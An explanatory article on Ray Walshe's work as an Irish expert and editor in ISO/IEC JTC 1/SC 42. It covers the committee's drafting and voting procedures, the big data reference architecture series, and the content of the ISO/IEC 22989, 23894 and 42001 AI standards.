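# Ray Walshe's work in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the international AI standards committee

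## What is SC 42, and how does a national expert take part in it?

Ray Walshe is an assistant professor at Dublin City University (DCU) who has worked for Ireland in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the committee that writes international standards on artificial intelligence. He is also a senior researcher at ADAPT, a research centre at DCU. He began as a software engineer, consultant and project manager with LM Ericsson, Software and Systems Engineering Limited and Siemens, and joined DCU's School of Computing in 1995, according to ADAPT's *Asst Prof Ray Walshe*.

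Subcommittee 42 (SC 42) covers artificial intelligence. It is one of the subcommittees of Joint Technical Committee 1 (JTC 1), the information technology committee shared by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Countries belong to ISO and IEC through their national standards organisations, known as national bodies.

### The committee

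JTC 1 resolved to create SC 42 at a plenary meeting in Vladivostok in 2017. The management boards of ISO and IEC took up the proposal that November (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024), and the new committee first met in Beijing in April 2018. ISO's board had excluded "societal concerns" from the programme of work. In Beijing, the committee asked the board to lift the exclusion, arguing that the term was very broad and fell partly within JTC 1's field. The board agreed, which allowed SC 42 to take on documents about ethics as well as technical matters. At the same meeting, the committee endorsed the transfer of JTC 1's big data projects to SC 42, including the standard that Walshe edited.

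SC 42's scope is to write standards on AI, act as "focus and proponent" for JTC 1's AI programme, and give guidance to other ISO, IEC and JTC 1 committees that develop AI applications. Most of its documents are therefore "horizontal", meaning they deal with terminology, data quality or risk in any industry, and committees for particular sectors can build on them.

Wael William Diab of the United States has chaired SC 42 from the start, and ISO lists his current term as running to the end of 2027. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the US national body, provides the secretariat. Working groups do the drafting, and ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists five of them. WG 1 writes the foundational standards, such as the one on terminology, and WG 2 handles data, including the big data series. WG 3 covers trustworthiness, which includes bias, robustness and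 explainability. WG 4 collects examples of how AI is used and writes guidance for applying it, and WG 5 deals with the computing methods inside AI systems.

SC 42 also has six joint groups with committees for software engineering, health informatics, functional safety, language, conformity assessment and financial services. A seventh, on the governance of AI in organisations, disbanded in April 2022 after publishing its standard.

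National bodies join either as P-members (participating members), which must vote and contribute to meetings, or as O-members (observers), which receive the documents and may comment and attend. In January 2019, Diab counted 22 P-members, 11 O-members and ten projects in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a set of slides for a United Nations telecommunications workshop. Later counts come from ISO's committee page (archived in December 2020), Deussen's *Overview & major standardization achievements of the International Standardization Committee* (2022), Diab's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and the committee's business plan. The latest is in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet.

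| Date | P-members | O-members | Published | In development | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | 22 | 11 | – | 10 | Diab |
| December 2020 | 31 | 16 | 6 | 22 | ISO |
| November 2022 | 35 | 16 | 15 | 25 | Deussen |
| February 2024 | 39 | 25 | 25 | 35 | Diab |
| September 2025 | 49 | 26 | 40 | 61 | ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 |
| July 2026 | – | – | 44 | 48 | Portail Qualité |

The drop from 61 projects to 48 may come from different ways of counting, since the number of published documents rose by only four over the same months. By September 2025 the committee had more than 800 experts. It holds plenaries in spring and autumn, and about 250 people attend each one, half of them online. Dublin hosted the third plenary in April 2019.

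### From proposal to published standard

ISO and IEC committees follow the same rulebook, the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1. Its current edition, ISO/IEC (2026), came into force on 5 October 2026 and replaced the separate supplements of ISO, IEC and JTC 1, as ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Newsletter No.10 (Q2 2026)* (2026) had announced. Walshe drafted for SC 42 under the older texts.

**Proposal.** A project usually starts with a proposal from a national body. In October 2018 SC 42 was considering proposals from China, India, Germany and Canada. An organisation in liaison can also propose a project, as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has since done. According to AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance*, the proposer has to show that the work is necessary, for example to meet a market need, and that it falls within the committee's scope. The P-members then vote. In recent years approval has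 required two-thirds of those voting to be in favour and at least five of them to promise to supply experts. Otherwise the proposal fails or goes back to the proposer to be defined further.

At the **working draft** stage, the committee assigns the project to a working group and confirms an editor. Experts contribute text and comments, the group discusses them, and the editor writes the agreed changes into the next version. A project can go through several working drafts, and one part of the big data series was on its fourth by April 2019. Countries do not vote at this stage. The group works by consensus, which under the Directives requires it to resolve substantial objections but not to reach unanimity.

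Reaching agreement can be slow. The group writing SC 42's terminology standard spent four years on the definition of artificial intelligence. Peter Deussen of Microsoft, who edited another of the committee's standards, described the result as "highly controversial and disputed up to the last minute". In April 2019 the group replaced five competing definitions with one, but the argument continued. Deussen reports that the experts never agreed on a definition of AI as a property of a system, and settled for defining it as a field of research and development.

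**Committee draft.** The text leaves the working group and goes to the national bodies for comment. Each is supposed to gather the views of interested parties at home and submit a national position. The working group goes through the comments, and the editor revises the draft again. The chair then judges what should happen next, still on the basis of consensus. According to ISO's *Stage codes*, the draft can move on to the next stage or return to the working group, or the committee can delete the project.

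The **Draft International Standard (DIS)** is the first full draft that countries vote to approve or reject. Every national body may vote, including those that are not members of SC 42, and P-members must. The ballot lasts 12 weeks. Under ISO's rule for this stage, which excludes abstentions, a DIS passes if two-thirds of the P-members voting are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative.

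A draft can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose all 49 P-members vote and 16 of them vote no. The 33 votes in favour meet the two-thirds requirement, but the 16 against are nearly a third of the votes, above the one-quarter limit, so the draft fails. If 15 countries outside the P-membership also vote yes, the 16 negatives are exactly a quarter of 64 votes, and the draft passes. Countries that took no part in the writing can therefore decide the outcome. A draft that fails goes back to the committee for revision.

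**Final draft and publication.** If the comments on the DIS lead to no technical change, the text can go straight to publication. Otherwise, national bodies vote once more, on a Final Draft International Standard. According to *ISO Standards lifecycle*, a guide by the consultancy Critical Catalyst, this ballot lasts eight weeks and uses the same two-thirds and one-quarter tests. ISO and IEC then publish the standard.

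The whole process takes years. In April 2019 SC 42 set a timetable for its standard on the governance of AI: committee draft in April 2020, DIS in November 2020, final draft in August 2021 and publication in November 2021. Diab dates its publication to April 2022. An amendment can take as long. In Seoul in April 2024, SC 42 reset the time allowed for an amendment to its terminology standard to 36 months (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024).

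### Who can do what

The distinction that matters most for Walshe's role is between arguing and voting. Experts argue in working groups, and countries vote.

A P-member appoints its experts individually, and under the Directives they act "in a personal capacity", not as its official representatives. An Irish expert may therefore defend a wording that Ireland later votes against, although the Directives recommend that experts keep in close contact with the body that appointed them. Experts have no vote of their own. Only registered experts may take part, except for guests, whom a convenor can invite for no more than two meetings.

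The editor has more influence on the text than other experts, because the group works from the editor's draft and never debates many of the small choices of structure and wording. But an editor cannot put in a change that the group has refused, or move a draft to its next stage. The committee also decides who holds the post. At the Tokyo plenary in October 2019, SC 42 reappointed 13 project editors by resolution, including Walshe. An editor's name on a project is good evidence of who maintained the text, but much weaker evidence of who came up with the ideas in it.

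Convenors run the working groups and report to the committee, which appoints them for terms of up to three years and can reappoint them any number of times. Both the convenors and the chair of SC 42 must set national positions aside. The chair has no vote and cannot serve as a national delegate in the committee. If a vote is tied, discussion continues.

SC 42 works with other bodies through more than 85 liaisons, most of them with other ISO and IEC committees, which exchange documents and comments with it. Outside organisations fall into two main categories. Category A organisations, such as the European Commission, UNESCO and Consumers International, can appoint experts to working groups, who serve in a personal capacity as national experts do. Category C organisations, such as the European Parliament, take part only in working groups, and their representatives speak officially for the organisation.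 None of these organisations votes on drafts.

Each national body has one vote, whatever the size of its country. A P-member must vote on proposals, DISs and final drafts. If it fails to vote, it gets a reminder and becomes an observer unless it gives a satisfactory answer within four weeks. The Directives also encourage a national body to abstain if it lacks expert input or agreement within its country.

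Despite these rules on neutrality, governments still count the standards they lead. In November 2026 a Chinese official told a press conference that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards, 29 of them foundational and 49 for particular sectors, as reported in People's Daily Online's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Other countries can still vote down a project, but leading it gives a country's people a part in drafting the first text. For a small country, that may matter more than its one vote among 49 P-members.

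### Ireland's route

Ireland's national body is the National Standards Authority of Ireland (NSAI). Its consultative committee for information and communications technology follows JTC 1 as a whole, and one of that committee's subcommittees, NSAI/TC 02/SC 18, is the Irish mirror committee for AI. A mirror committee follows an international committee and prepares its country's comments and votes. People who want to take part register with the NSAI. Some members of the Irish group go on to serve as experts in SC 42's working groups, as delegates at its plenaries, or as convenors and project leaders, according to NSAI's *ICT Standards Committee*. An Irish expert can therefore argue a point first as an individual in the working group and again in the mirror committee, when it decides Ireland's position on the draft.

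The same subcommittee mirrors CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the AI committee of two European standards organisations. JTC 21 writes standards to meet European needs, above all to support EU legislation, and it also considers SC 42's documents for adoption in Europe. In 2022 Deussen expected it to adopt several under the Vienna Agreement, which governs cooperation between ISO and its European counterpart. By July 2026 JTC 21 had 18 published documents and 35 in development, according to Portail Qualité. Luxembourg, like Ireland, has one national group for both committees, and Luxembourg's has 28 delegates. Sharing a group means a small country needs fewer people, and those who debated an international text can assess it again when JTC 21 considers it for Europe.

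Ireland is well represented among SC 42's post-holders. In September 2025, Marta Janczarski convened WG 1, David Filip convened WG 3, and Aditya Mohan was joint convenor of the group on financial services. All three were affiliated with the NSAI. Walshe does not appear in ISO/IEC JTC 1's list of SC 42's current and former officers. The committee's records show him instead as editor of one part of the big data reference architecture.

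## What did Walshe work on in the committee?

Walshe began working on big data standards before SC 42 existed, as an editor in WG 9, JTC 1's working group on big data. When JTC 1 transferred that group's projects to SC 42, its new AI committee, he moved with them. His main project in SC 42 was ISO/IEC 20547-3, a reference architecture for big data systems, which the committee published in March 2020.

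### From WG 9 to SC 42

ISO and IEC defined big data in 2019 as datasets whose volume, variety, speed or variability calls for scalable technology, which in practice means many computers sharing the work. In June 2012, at JTC 1's request, its data management subcommittee, SC 32, appointed an ad hoc group to study analytics and big data. In November 2013 JTC 1 created its own study group and gave it a year to survey existing standards and report on the gaps. A year later, at its plenary in Abu Dhabi, JTC 1 set up a working group, WG 9. Wo Chang of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) convened the JTC 1 study group and then WG 9.

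WG 9's first task, according to JTC 1's *WG 9 Big Data* (2017), was to write foundational standards that other groups could build on. It started two projects, a vocabulary (ISO/IEC 20546) and a five-part reference architecture (ISO/IEC 20547). JTC 1's information security committee, SC 27, took on part 4, which covers security and privacy. WG 9 also hoped to standardise the interfaces between the architecture's components and, later, the tools for managing them.

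In 2017 JTC 1 resolved to transfer the whole programme to SC 42. Diab dates the move to May 2018 and says it was made because data analytics interests people in both fields. WG 9 disbanded, and its projects went to SC 42's WG 2, with Chang continuing as convenor.

Walshe also ran public workshops alongside the WG 9 meetings. Michel (2017), who interviewed him for Irish Tech News, credits him with starting them as outreach for the group. NSAI listed him as chair of the organising committee for the first workshop, which it supported. The other members were Chang, Abdellatif Benjelloun Touimi of Huawei, and Wael William Diab, then at FutureWei and later chair of SC 42.

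That first workshop lasted a day and was held in Dublin in March 2016, just before WG 9 met there. It drew 16 speakers and more than 50 participants. Half-day workshops followed in Beijing in July, with more than 80 participants, and in Virginia at the end of the year, with more than 20. WG 9 used the workshops partly to recruit experts. Walshe again chaired the fifth, at DCU in August 2017. Michel dates the series from 2015, but JTC 1's list begins with the 2016 Dublin workshop.

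### Who edited what

By late 2016, WG 9 had assigned a lead editor and one or more co-editors to each of the four parts of the series that it kept.

| Part of ISO/IEC 20547 | Type | Lead editor | Co-editors | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Framework and application process | Technical Report | David Boyd (US) | Suwook Ha (South Korea), Ray Walshe (Ireland) | August 2020 |
| 2: Use cases and derived requirements | Technical Report | Ray Walshe | Suwook Ha | January 2018 |
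| 3: Reference architecture | International Standard | Ray Walshe | David Boyd, Liang Guang (China), Toshihiro Suzuki (Japan) | March 2020 |
| 5: Standards roadmap | Technical Report | David Boyd | Toshihiro Suzuki, Abdellatif Benjelloun Touimi (UK) | February 2018 |

Walshe's later conference biography, *Ray Walshe*, lists him as lead editor of part 3 and editor of parts 1, 2 and 5. The claim to part 5 does not match the 2016 line-up. He may have joined that project in the year or so before publication, or he may have counted contributions to the series more loosely. ISO and IEC credit their standards to committees and do not print the editors' names, so the published documents cannot resolve the discrepancy. The evidence for his role on part 3 is stronger. Diab named him as its editor in 2019, and SC 42 reappointed him that October.

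Boyd, not Walshe, was editing the vocabulary standard by 2019, but an early ballot on it gives an idea of how WG 9 reached agreement. The group issued a committee draft in March 2016, when national bodies both voted and commented on such drafts. Nine countries approved it as it stood, five approved it with comments, two disapproved with comments, and 15 abstained.

Of the 16 countries that took a position, 14 were in favour, but WG 9 did not send the draft forward. It spent two teleconferences that August on the comments and planned a second committee draft for its meeting in Virginia. Under a consensus rule, two reasoned objections can hold up a text that would easily win a vote. Nearly half of the countries that replied abstained, so the international agreement on the draft was among 14 countries. SC 42 published the vocabulary in February 2019, almost three years after that first committee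 draft.

### The use cases in part 2

In this series, a use case is a short account of a real application from which an architect can work out what a system needs. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Big data reference architecture — Part 2* (2018) contains 52 use cases in nine fields, one of which is "deep learning and social media", with six cases. The 52 include the US census, web search, cargo shipping, electronic medical records and the search for the Higgs particle at CERN.

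NIST supplied 51 of the 52. It launched a public working group on big data in June 2013. People from industry, universities and government used a standard form to describe their applications to the group. The form asked about goals, hardware, software, the size and speed of the data, methods of analysis, and privacy. NIST (2019) names Chang and Geoffrey Fox of Indiana University as the editors of its collection, and Walshe is not among the contributors it acknowledges.

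The two collections differ only slightly. The ISO/IEC report has one extra case, on managing home energy use. "Netflix Movie Service" became "Multi-media streaming service", and in most places NIST's "requirements" became "technical considerations", probably because a Technical Report may not set requirements. ISO and IEC reprinted the submissions unaltered, and these take up well over half of the report's 252 pages. As lead editor of part 2, Walshe therefore mostly fitted other people's material into an ISO format.

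The cases were also meant to inform part 3. The working group first listed the technical needs of each application. For example, Mendeley, a service for sharing research papers, was receiving 500,000 to 700,000 documents per weekday and had to recognise slightly different copies of the same paper without comparing every document with every other. The group then merged these needs into a general list for the reference architecture. NIST had already used the same method on the same 51 cases to design its own reference architecture.

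### The reference architecture in part 3

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Big data reference architecture — Part 3* (2020) is much shorter, at 38 pages. It supplies a vocabulary and a set of diagrams rather than a description of any particular system. A government department, for example, can use them to describe the system it wants and compare what different vendors offer.

The text takes its definition of a reference architecture from the US Department of Defense, which calls it an "authoritative source of information" on a subject that "guides and constrains" the architectures based on it. Part 1 defines the term as a "proven template solution" for a field. Walshe and Boyd edited both parts, yet the series has two definitions of its central idea. The Department of Defense's is closer to a rule, while part 1's is closer to a model to copy.

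In part 3, ISO/IEC distinguish four views of a big data system: user, functional, implementation and deployment. The standard covers only the first two, because the others depend on particular products.

The **user view** is about who does what. A party is a person or organisation, and a role is a set of activities with a common purpose. There are five roles, three of which have sub-roles:

- The *big data provider* supplies the data.
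- The *big data application provider* turns the data into something useful. Its sub-roles are collection, preparation, analytics, visualisation and access.
- The *big data framework provider* supplies the computing on which the application runs, with sub-roles for infrastructure, platforms and processing.
- The *big data service partner* supports the others as a service developer, an auditor or a system orchestrator.
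- The *big data consumer* uses the results.

The **functional view** describes what the system must contain to support those activities. Its functional components are arranged in four layers: application, processing, platform and resource. Some functions, such as security, span several layers.

Three **cross-cutting aspects** apply to both views: security and privacy, management, and data governance. In this standard, data governance means planning strategically for data as an asset, and carrying out and monitoring the plan.

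Part 3 largely combines NIST's architecture with ISO/IEC 17789, an earlier reference architecture for cloud computing, and adds data governance. Like part 3, NIST's architecture has a data provider, an application provider, a framework provider and a data consumer. NIST's fifth role, the system orchestrator, became a sub-role in part 3, and its "fabrics" for management and for security and privacy correspond to two of part 3's cross-cutting aspects. The definitions of role, sub-role, activity and functional component come from ISO/IEC 17789, as does the diagram notation. There is no record of what each of part 3's four editors contributed.

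### An example: the US National Archives

The second use case in part 2 concerns the US National Archives and Records Administration, which takes in government records, preserves them and makes them searchable. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Big data reference architecture — Part 1* (2020) sets out a procedure for applying the architecture to a case like this. An architect identifies the people involved and their concerns, assigns them roles, describes their activities, chooses components to carry out those activities, and finally checks that each concern has been met. Applied to the archives, the result would look roughly like this:

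| Activity | Role (sub-role) | Main layers |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies hand over records | Big data provider | – |
| The archives take physical and legal custody | Application provider (collection) | Application |
| Staff and software scan for viruses, remove empty files, index and categorise records, and convert old formats | Application provider (preparation) | Application, processing |
| Specialists search the records for evidence in legal matters | Application provider (analytics) | Application, processing |
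| The search service answers requests | Application provider (access) | Application |
| Commercial databases hold hundreds of terabytes of records | Framework provider (infrastructure, platform) | Platform, resource |
| Officials and the public read the records | Big data consumer | – |

Separating sensitive records from the rest falls under security and privacy, and the rules on custody and long-term preservation fall under data governance.

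The use case also covers a possible future in which agencies keep their records in several commercial clouds and the archives take custody without moving them. In the architecture's terms, the cloud companies would become the infrastructure provider, while the archives would keep most of the application provider's work. The archives can now decide alone who scans the files and who controls access, but they would then have to settle both by contract. Drawing up the table helps an architect notice such questions early, though it does not show which database to buy. Some of the entries are also a matter of judgement, since indexing could belong equally well to the platform or to preparation.

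### From draft to publication

Part 3 had completed its first ballot as a Draft International Standard (DIS) by January 2019. Diab's slides from that month show that the next step, a meeting to resolve the national bodies' comments, had not yet been scheduled. By March the group had held the meeting and was aiming for a second DIS.

A repeat ballot at this stage suggests that the comments led to substantial changes, or that the first draft fell short of the votes it needed. Diab's slides do not give the result. Walshe, as editor, had to do another full revision, and the national bodies had to vote again.

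When SC 42 met in Dublin in the week of 8 April 2019, part 3, Walshe's standard on the architecture, was between the two drafts, and part 1 was still at an early stage. Part 3 was published in March 2020, almost five years after WG 9 first met. Part 1, which introduces the series and explains how to use the architecture, followed in August 2020.

### Use and current status

Ireland adopted the ISO/IEC text of part 3 as an Irish Standard in May 2021, and BSI's *Information technology. Big data reference architecture* (2022) is the identical British edition. Adoption adds a document to a national catalogue but is weak evidence of how many organisations use it.

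Evidence of practical use is harder to find. One reason is that part 3 of the standard prescribes no design, so an organisation that uses it to plan a system or write a tender gets no certificate. Price may be another reason, since ISO/IEC charge 227 Swiss francs for part 2, while NIST offers nearly all the same use cases for free.

Later work on data in SC 42 built on the series. In 2019 the committee was studying a Chinese proposal on interfaces, similar to the second stage of WG 9's old plan, and an Indian proposal on managing business processes for analytics. NSAI's *Annual Report 2021* on its information technology committees records that by 2021 SC 42 had a management framework for big data analytics nearing publication and new projects on data quality for machine learning. WG 2, formerly called "Big data", is now called "Data".

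Part 3 is still in force. ISO reviews each standard about every five years, when national bodies vote on whether to keep, revise or withdraw it. In July 2026 ISO/IEC listed part 3 at "close of review", meaning the vote had ended but ISO had not yet posted a decision. Part 2 remains listed as published.

### Liaison roles and an award

Walshe's conference biography lists two further roles in SC 42, as liaison to the European Commission and to AG 15, a JTC 1 advisory group on standards and regulation. The biography is the only source for these roles. Both would have exposed him to the question of how international standards fit with EU law.

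The NSAI came closest to confirming Walshe's SC 42 liaison roles when it said that Irish experts held liaison roles in 2021, "including between ISO/IEC JTC 1 and the European Commission". It did not name the experts, and it referred to JTC 1, not SC 42. DCU's *Ray Walshe Biography* (2021) lists him as a member of a strategic advisory board of JTC 21, the European AI committee, and of two European Commission groups on standardisation, but does not mention the SC 42 liaisons. His name is also missing from the liaison officers in Diab's 2019 slides. That omission is weak evidence against his having held the roles, because Diab's lists did not include the Commission or AG 15 at all, and Walshe could have taken up the posts later.

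There is better evidence for two of his posts outside SC 42. The NSAI reported that in 2021 he became convenor of the working group on IT governance in SC 40, another JTC 1 subcommittee, and that he chaired the Irish mirror committee on the internet of things and digital twins. The SC 40 post is more senior than any listed for him in SC 42's own documents.

In October 2021 the NSAI gave Walshe its 1997 Award, which honours its committee members for significant contributions over many years. Two NSAI standards officers, Noleen Campbell and Barry Smith, nominated him, according to ADAPT Centre's *Professor Ray Walshe Wins NSAI 1997 Award* (2021). NSAI's *Standards Forum 2021* (2021) lists six recipients, including a fire safety consultant and a civil engineer, although his employer's announcement called Walshe "the 2021 winner". The NSAI cited his membership of its information technology committee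 and did not single out his work on AI or big data.

### Other Irish participants

Two other people from Ireland were more involved in the standards SC 42 is best known for. David Filip led the committee's study group on trustworthiness and then became convenor of WG 3, the working group that replaced it. The NSAI provided WG 3's secretariat. By March 2019 WG 3 was responsible for reports on bias, robustness and trustworthiness, and for the new project on AI risk management, which Peter Deussen edited. Filip also chaired the Irish mirror committee for AI, which had 29 members in 2021.

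Marta Janczarski joined that mirror committee in 2021 and became project editor in WG 1 for SC 42's certifiable AI management system standard, later ISO/IEC 42001. Walshe had held the same role for the big data architecture.

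## What do the committee's main AI standards say?

Of SC 42's three main AI standards, ISO/IEC 22989 defines terms, ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing risk, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. Their known editors include Peter Deussen and Marta Janczarski. No known committee record or biography names Walshe as an editor of any of the three.

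India has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). The standard relies on ISO/IEC 22989 for its vocabulary and mentions ISO/IEC 23894 only in notes and background material, which impose no requirements. An organisation can therefore be certified under ISO/IEC 42001 while managing AI risk by some other method.

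### ISO/IEC 22989: terms, roles and life cycle

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defines an AI system as an "engineered system" that produces outputs such as "content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions" to meet objectives people set. The system does not have to learn from data, so expert systems, which draw conclusions from knowledge that human specialists supply, also count. Read literally, the definition may cover a spreadsheet that forecasts sales, so an organisation applying ISO/IEC 42001 still has to decide which of its software to treat as AI.

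Some of the other definitions differ from everyday usage. An automated system works without human intervention under specified conditions. An autonomous system can change its own goal or intended domain without outside control. A self-driving car that goes where its passenger chooses is therefore automated but not autonomous. "General AI" means a system that performs a broad range of tasks satisfactorily, which today's general-purpose language models do. According to a note, people often reserve the term for systems that can perform every task a human can.

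The standard also sorts the people and organisations involved with an AI system into six roles. The examples below come from ISO/IEC 42001 and the contents list of the Australian edition of ISO/IEC 22989 (Standards Australia, 2023).

| Role | What the holder does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI provider | Offers AI platforms, products or services | Platform provider |
| AI producer | Designs and builds AI systems | Developer |
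| AI customer | Uses an AI product or service | User |
| AI partner | Supplies services to the others | Data provider, system integrator, auditor |
| AI subject | Experiences the system's effects | Person whose data the system processes |
| Relevant authority | Makes or enforces rules | Policymaker, regulator |

One organisation can hold several roles, and under ISO/IEC 42001 its roles can determine which requirements and controls apply to it. ISO/IEC 22989 places evaluators among the partners, while ISO/IEC 42001 lists them with the producers, so companies that divide responsibilities by contract would do better to describe each task than to rely on the role names.

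The life cycle in ISO/IEC 22989 has eight stages: inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, continuous validation, re-evaluation, and retirement. Continuous validation matters most for systems that keep learning in use, because testing before release is a poor guide to how they will behave months later. At re-evaluation, the organisation checks whether the system still meets its objectives or needs new ones.

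The first edition of SC 42's AI concepts and terminology standard appeared in July 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, and has no entry for large language models. To fill the gap, SC 42 has drafted an amendment on generative AI, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 1* (2025). National bodies voted on it from 25 August to 17 November 2025, and the close of that vote is the latest stage it has reached. The European version is planned for publication on 17 March 2027. SC 42 registered a second amendment in October 2025, while the vote on the first was still open.

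The draft amendment defines a generative AI system as one intended to generate new content, including new ways of expressing existing information. It defines a foundation model as one that people can use for, or readily adapt to, a wide range of tasks. It describes AI alignment as the effort to keep the use and outcomes of AI systems in line with human values and expectations.

The new definition of a token as a unit that a model "treats as semantically meaningful" is questionable, because language models routinely split words into fragments that mean nothing on their own.

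### ISO/IEC 23894: managing risk

ISO 31000 is ISO's general standard on risk management, for any organisation and any kind of risk. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023) adapts it to AI. It keeps ISO 31000's division into principles, framework and process, as well as headings such as "Leadership and commitment", and adds material on AI under them.

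Both standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so a risk can be good or bad. The process runs as follows:

1. The organisation sets the context. It describes the AI system, its purpose and the people it could affect, and decides how much risk it will accept.
2. It identifies what could happen, why, and with what consequences.
3. It analyses each risk, estimating how serious the consequences would be and how likely they are.
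4. It evaluates the results against the limits it set at the start and decides which risks to deal with first.
5. It treats those risks. It can abandon the activity, remove the source of the risk, make the event less likely or less harmful, share the risk with someone else, or knowingly accept it.

Throughout, the organisation consults the people concerned, monitors the risks and keeps records.

AI changes the content of these steps more than their order. An ordinary business risk assessment may stop at losses to the business, but ISO/IEC 23894 also covers effects on individuals, groups and societies. It describes sources of risk that are specific to AI or that AI makes worse, which ISO/IEC 42001 summarises under seven headings:

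- a complex environment, such as a public road, where the system meets situations that nobody foresaw
- lack of transparency and explainability
- the level of automation
- machine learning itself, including poor or deliberately corrupted training data
- hardware faults, including errors when a trained model moves to different equipment
- problems in the life cycle, such as flawed design or neglected maintenance
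- the maturity of the technology

A technology's maturity can cause trouble because people do not yet know the limits of a new technology and may become complacent about an established one.

ISO/IEC 23894 is an International Standard that contains only guidance, which ISO/IEC say any organisation can adapt to its own circumstances. It sets no requirements, so an auditor cannot certify a company against it. CEN, one of the two European organisations behind JTC 21, approved the European edition, CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2024), on 12 February 2024.

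### ISO/IEC 42001: the management system

A management system, in this sense, is the set of policies, responsibilities and processes through which an organisation pursues its objectives. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same clause structure as ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, so a company that already follows one of those can extend its existing system. Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements:

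- **Clause 4, context.** The organisation works out its roles, the issues and interested parties that matter, and which of its activities the system will cover.
- **Clause 5, leadership.** Top management adopts an AI policy, provides resources and assigns responsibilities.
- **Clause 6, planning.** The organisation sets objectives and plans how to assess and treat risks and how to assess the system's impact on people.
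- **Clause 7, support.** It provides competent staff, makes them aware of the policy and controls its documents.
- **Clause 8, operation.** It carries out the plans, and repeats the assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes are due.
- **Clause 9, performance evaluation.** It measures results and audits itself, and top management reviews the whole system.
- **Clause 10, improvement.** When something goes wrong, it corrects the problem, looks for the cause and checks that the remedy worked.

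Clause 6 requires two assessments. In the **AI risk assessment**, the organisation identifies whatever could help or hinder its own objectives. The method must give "consistent, valid and comparable" results when repeated. The organisation assesses the consequences for itself, individuals and societies, estimates likelihood where it can, and compares each risk with its own criteria.

The **AI system impact assessment** starts with the people the system affects. It covers the consequences of deploying the system, using it as intended and misusing it in foreseeable ways. The standard's guidance suggests asking whether the system affects someone's legal position, life opportunities, well-being or human rights. The organisation must document the result and consider it in the risk assessment, but can decide whether to show it to anyone outside. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives fuller guidance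 on carrying out and documenting these assessments.

Annex A then lists 38 controls, which are measures for dealing with risk, in nine areas.

| Area of Annex A | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Give people a way to report concerns |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | Document the data and tools that the system uses |
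| A.5 Impact assessment | 4 | Assess effects on individuals and groups |
| A.6 Life cycle | 9 | Set criteria for testing the system |
| A.7 Data | 5 | Record where data came from |
| A.8 Information for interested parties | 4 | Plan how to tell users about incidents |
| A.9 Use | 3 | Use the system only as intended |
| A.10 Third parties and customers | 3 | Divide responsibilities with suppliers |

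These controls are not all compulsory. The organisation works out which controls it needs to address its risks, then compares them with Annex A to see whether it has missed any, and adds others if necessary. It records this in a **statement of applicability**, which lists the necessary controls and explains why controls were included or left out. One acceptable reason for leaving out a control is that the risk assessment found no need for it. The designated managers must then approve the treatment plan and accept any remaining risk.

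Annex B explains how to put each control into practice, but an organisation may adapt or replace this guidance. Most of the controls require the organisation to define, document or assess something. For example, they require it to set criteria for testing a model, but they set no maximum error rate.

### How certification works

Independent certification companies, not ISO or IEC, issue certificates, and national accreditation bodies check those companies' competence. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for companies that audit and certify AI management systems. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. Before the certification market developed, the Standards Council of Canada piloted conformity assessment under ISO/IEC 42001, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *ISO/IEC AI workshop sessions on 03 and 04 June*.

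A first certification involves two audits. In stage 1, the auditor mainly examines documents and judges whether the organisation is ready. In stage 2, the auditor looks for evidence that people do what the documents describe. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit in each year between.

The certificate applies to the management system, not to a person or a model. The AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* says the certified "organisation" can be a single department of a larger company. A customer therefore needs to read a certificate's scope before assuming it covers the product on sale.

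### An example: screening job applicants

Suppose a retailer buys a model that scores job applications and rejects the lowest-scoring ones. The supplier trained it on the retailer's hiring records.

The retailer uses ISO/IEC 22989 to identify each party's role. The supplier is the AI producer and provider, the retailer is the customer, its recruiters are the users, and the applicants are AI subjects. The retailer is also a data provider, since its records trained the model. That role is easy to miss, and it makes the retailer partly responsible for what the model learned.

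Next, the retailer follows the steps in ISO/IEC 23894. It decides that the pass rate for qualified women must be at least 80% of the rate for qualified men, a limit borrowed from a rule of thumb in US employment practice. It tests the model on 2,000 past applications from qualified people, half of them women. The model passes 400 of the 1,000 men and 240 of the 1,000 women, so the women's rate is 60% of the men's, well below the limit.

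The retailer traces the gap to two sources of risk: its past hires were mostly men, and the model rejects people without human involvement. It has the supplier retrain the model on more balanced data and tells recruiters to read every application the model would reject. In a second test, the model passes 350 women and 390 men, a ratio of 90%, and managers accept the remaining risk.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, the retailer also carries out an impact assessment, since a rejection affects someone's livelihood, and writes its statement of applicability. The full document would deal with all 38 controls. Some of its entries might read:

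| Control | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A.5.4 Impact on individuals | Include | Applicants can lose the chance of a job |
| A.6.2.3 Documentation of design | Exclude | The supplier designs the model |
| A.6.2.8 Event logs | Include | Recruiters must be able to trace a rejection |
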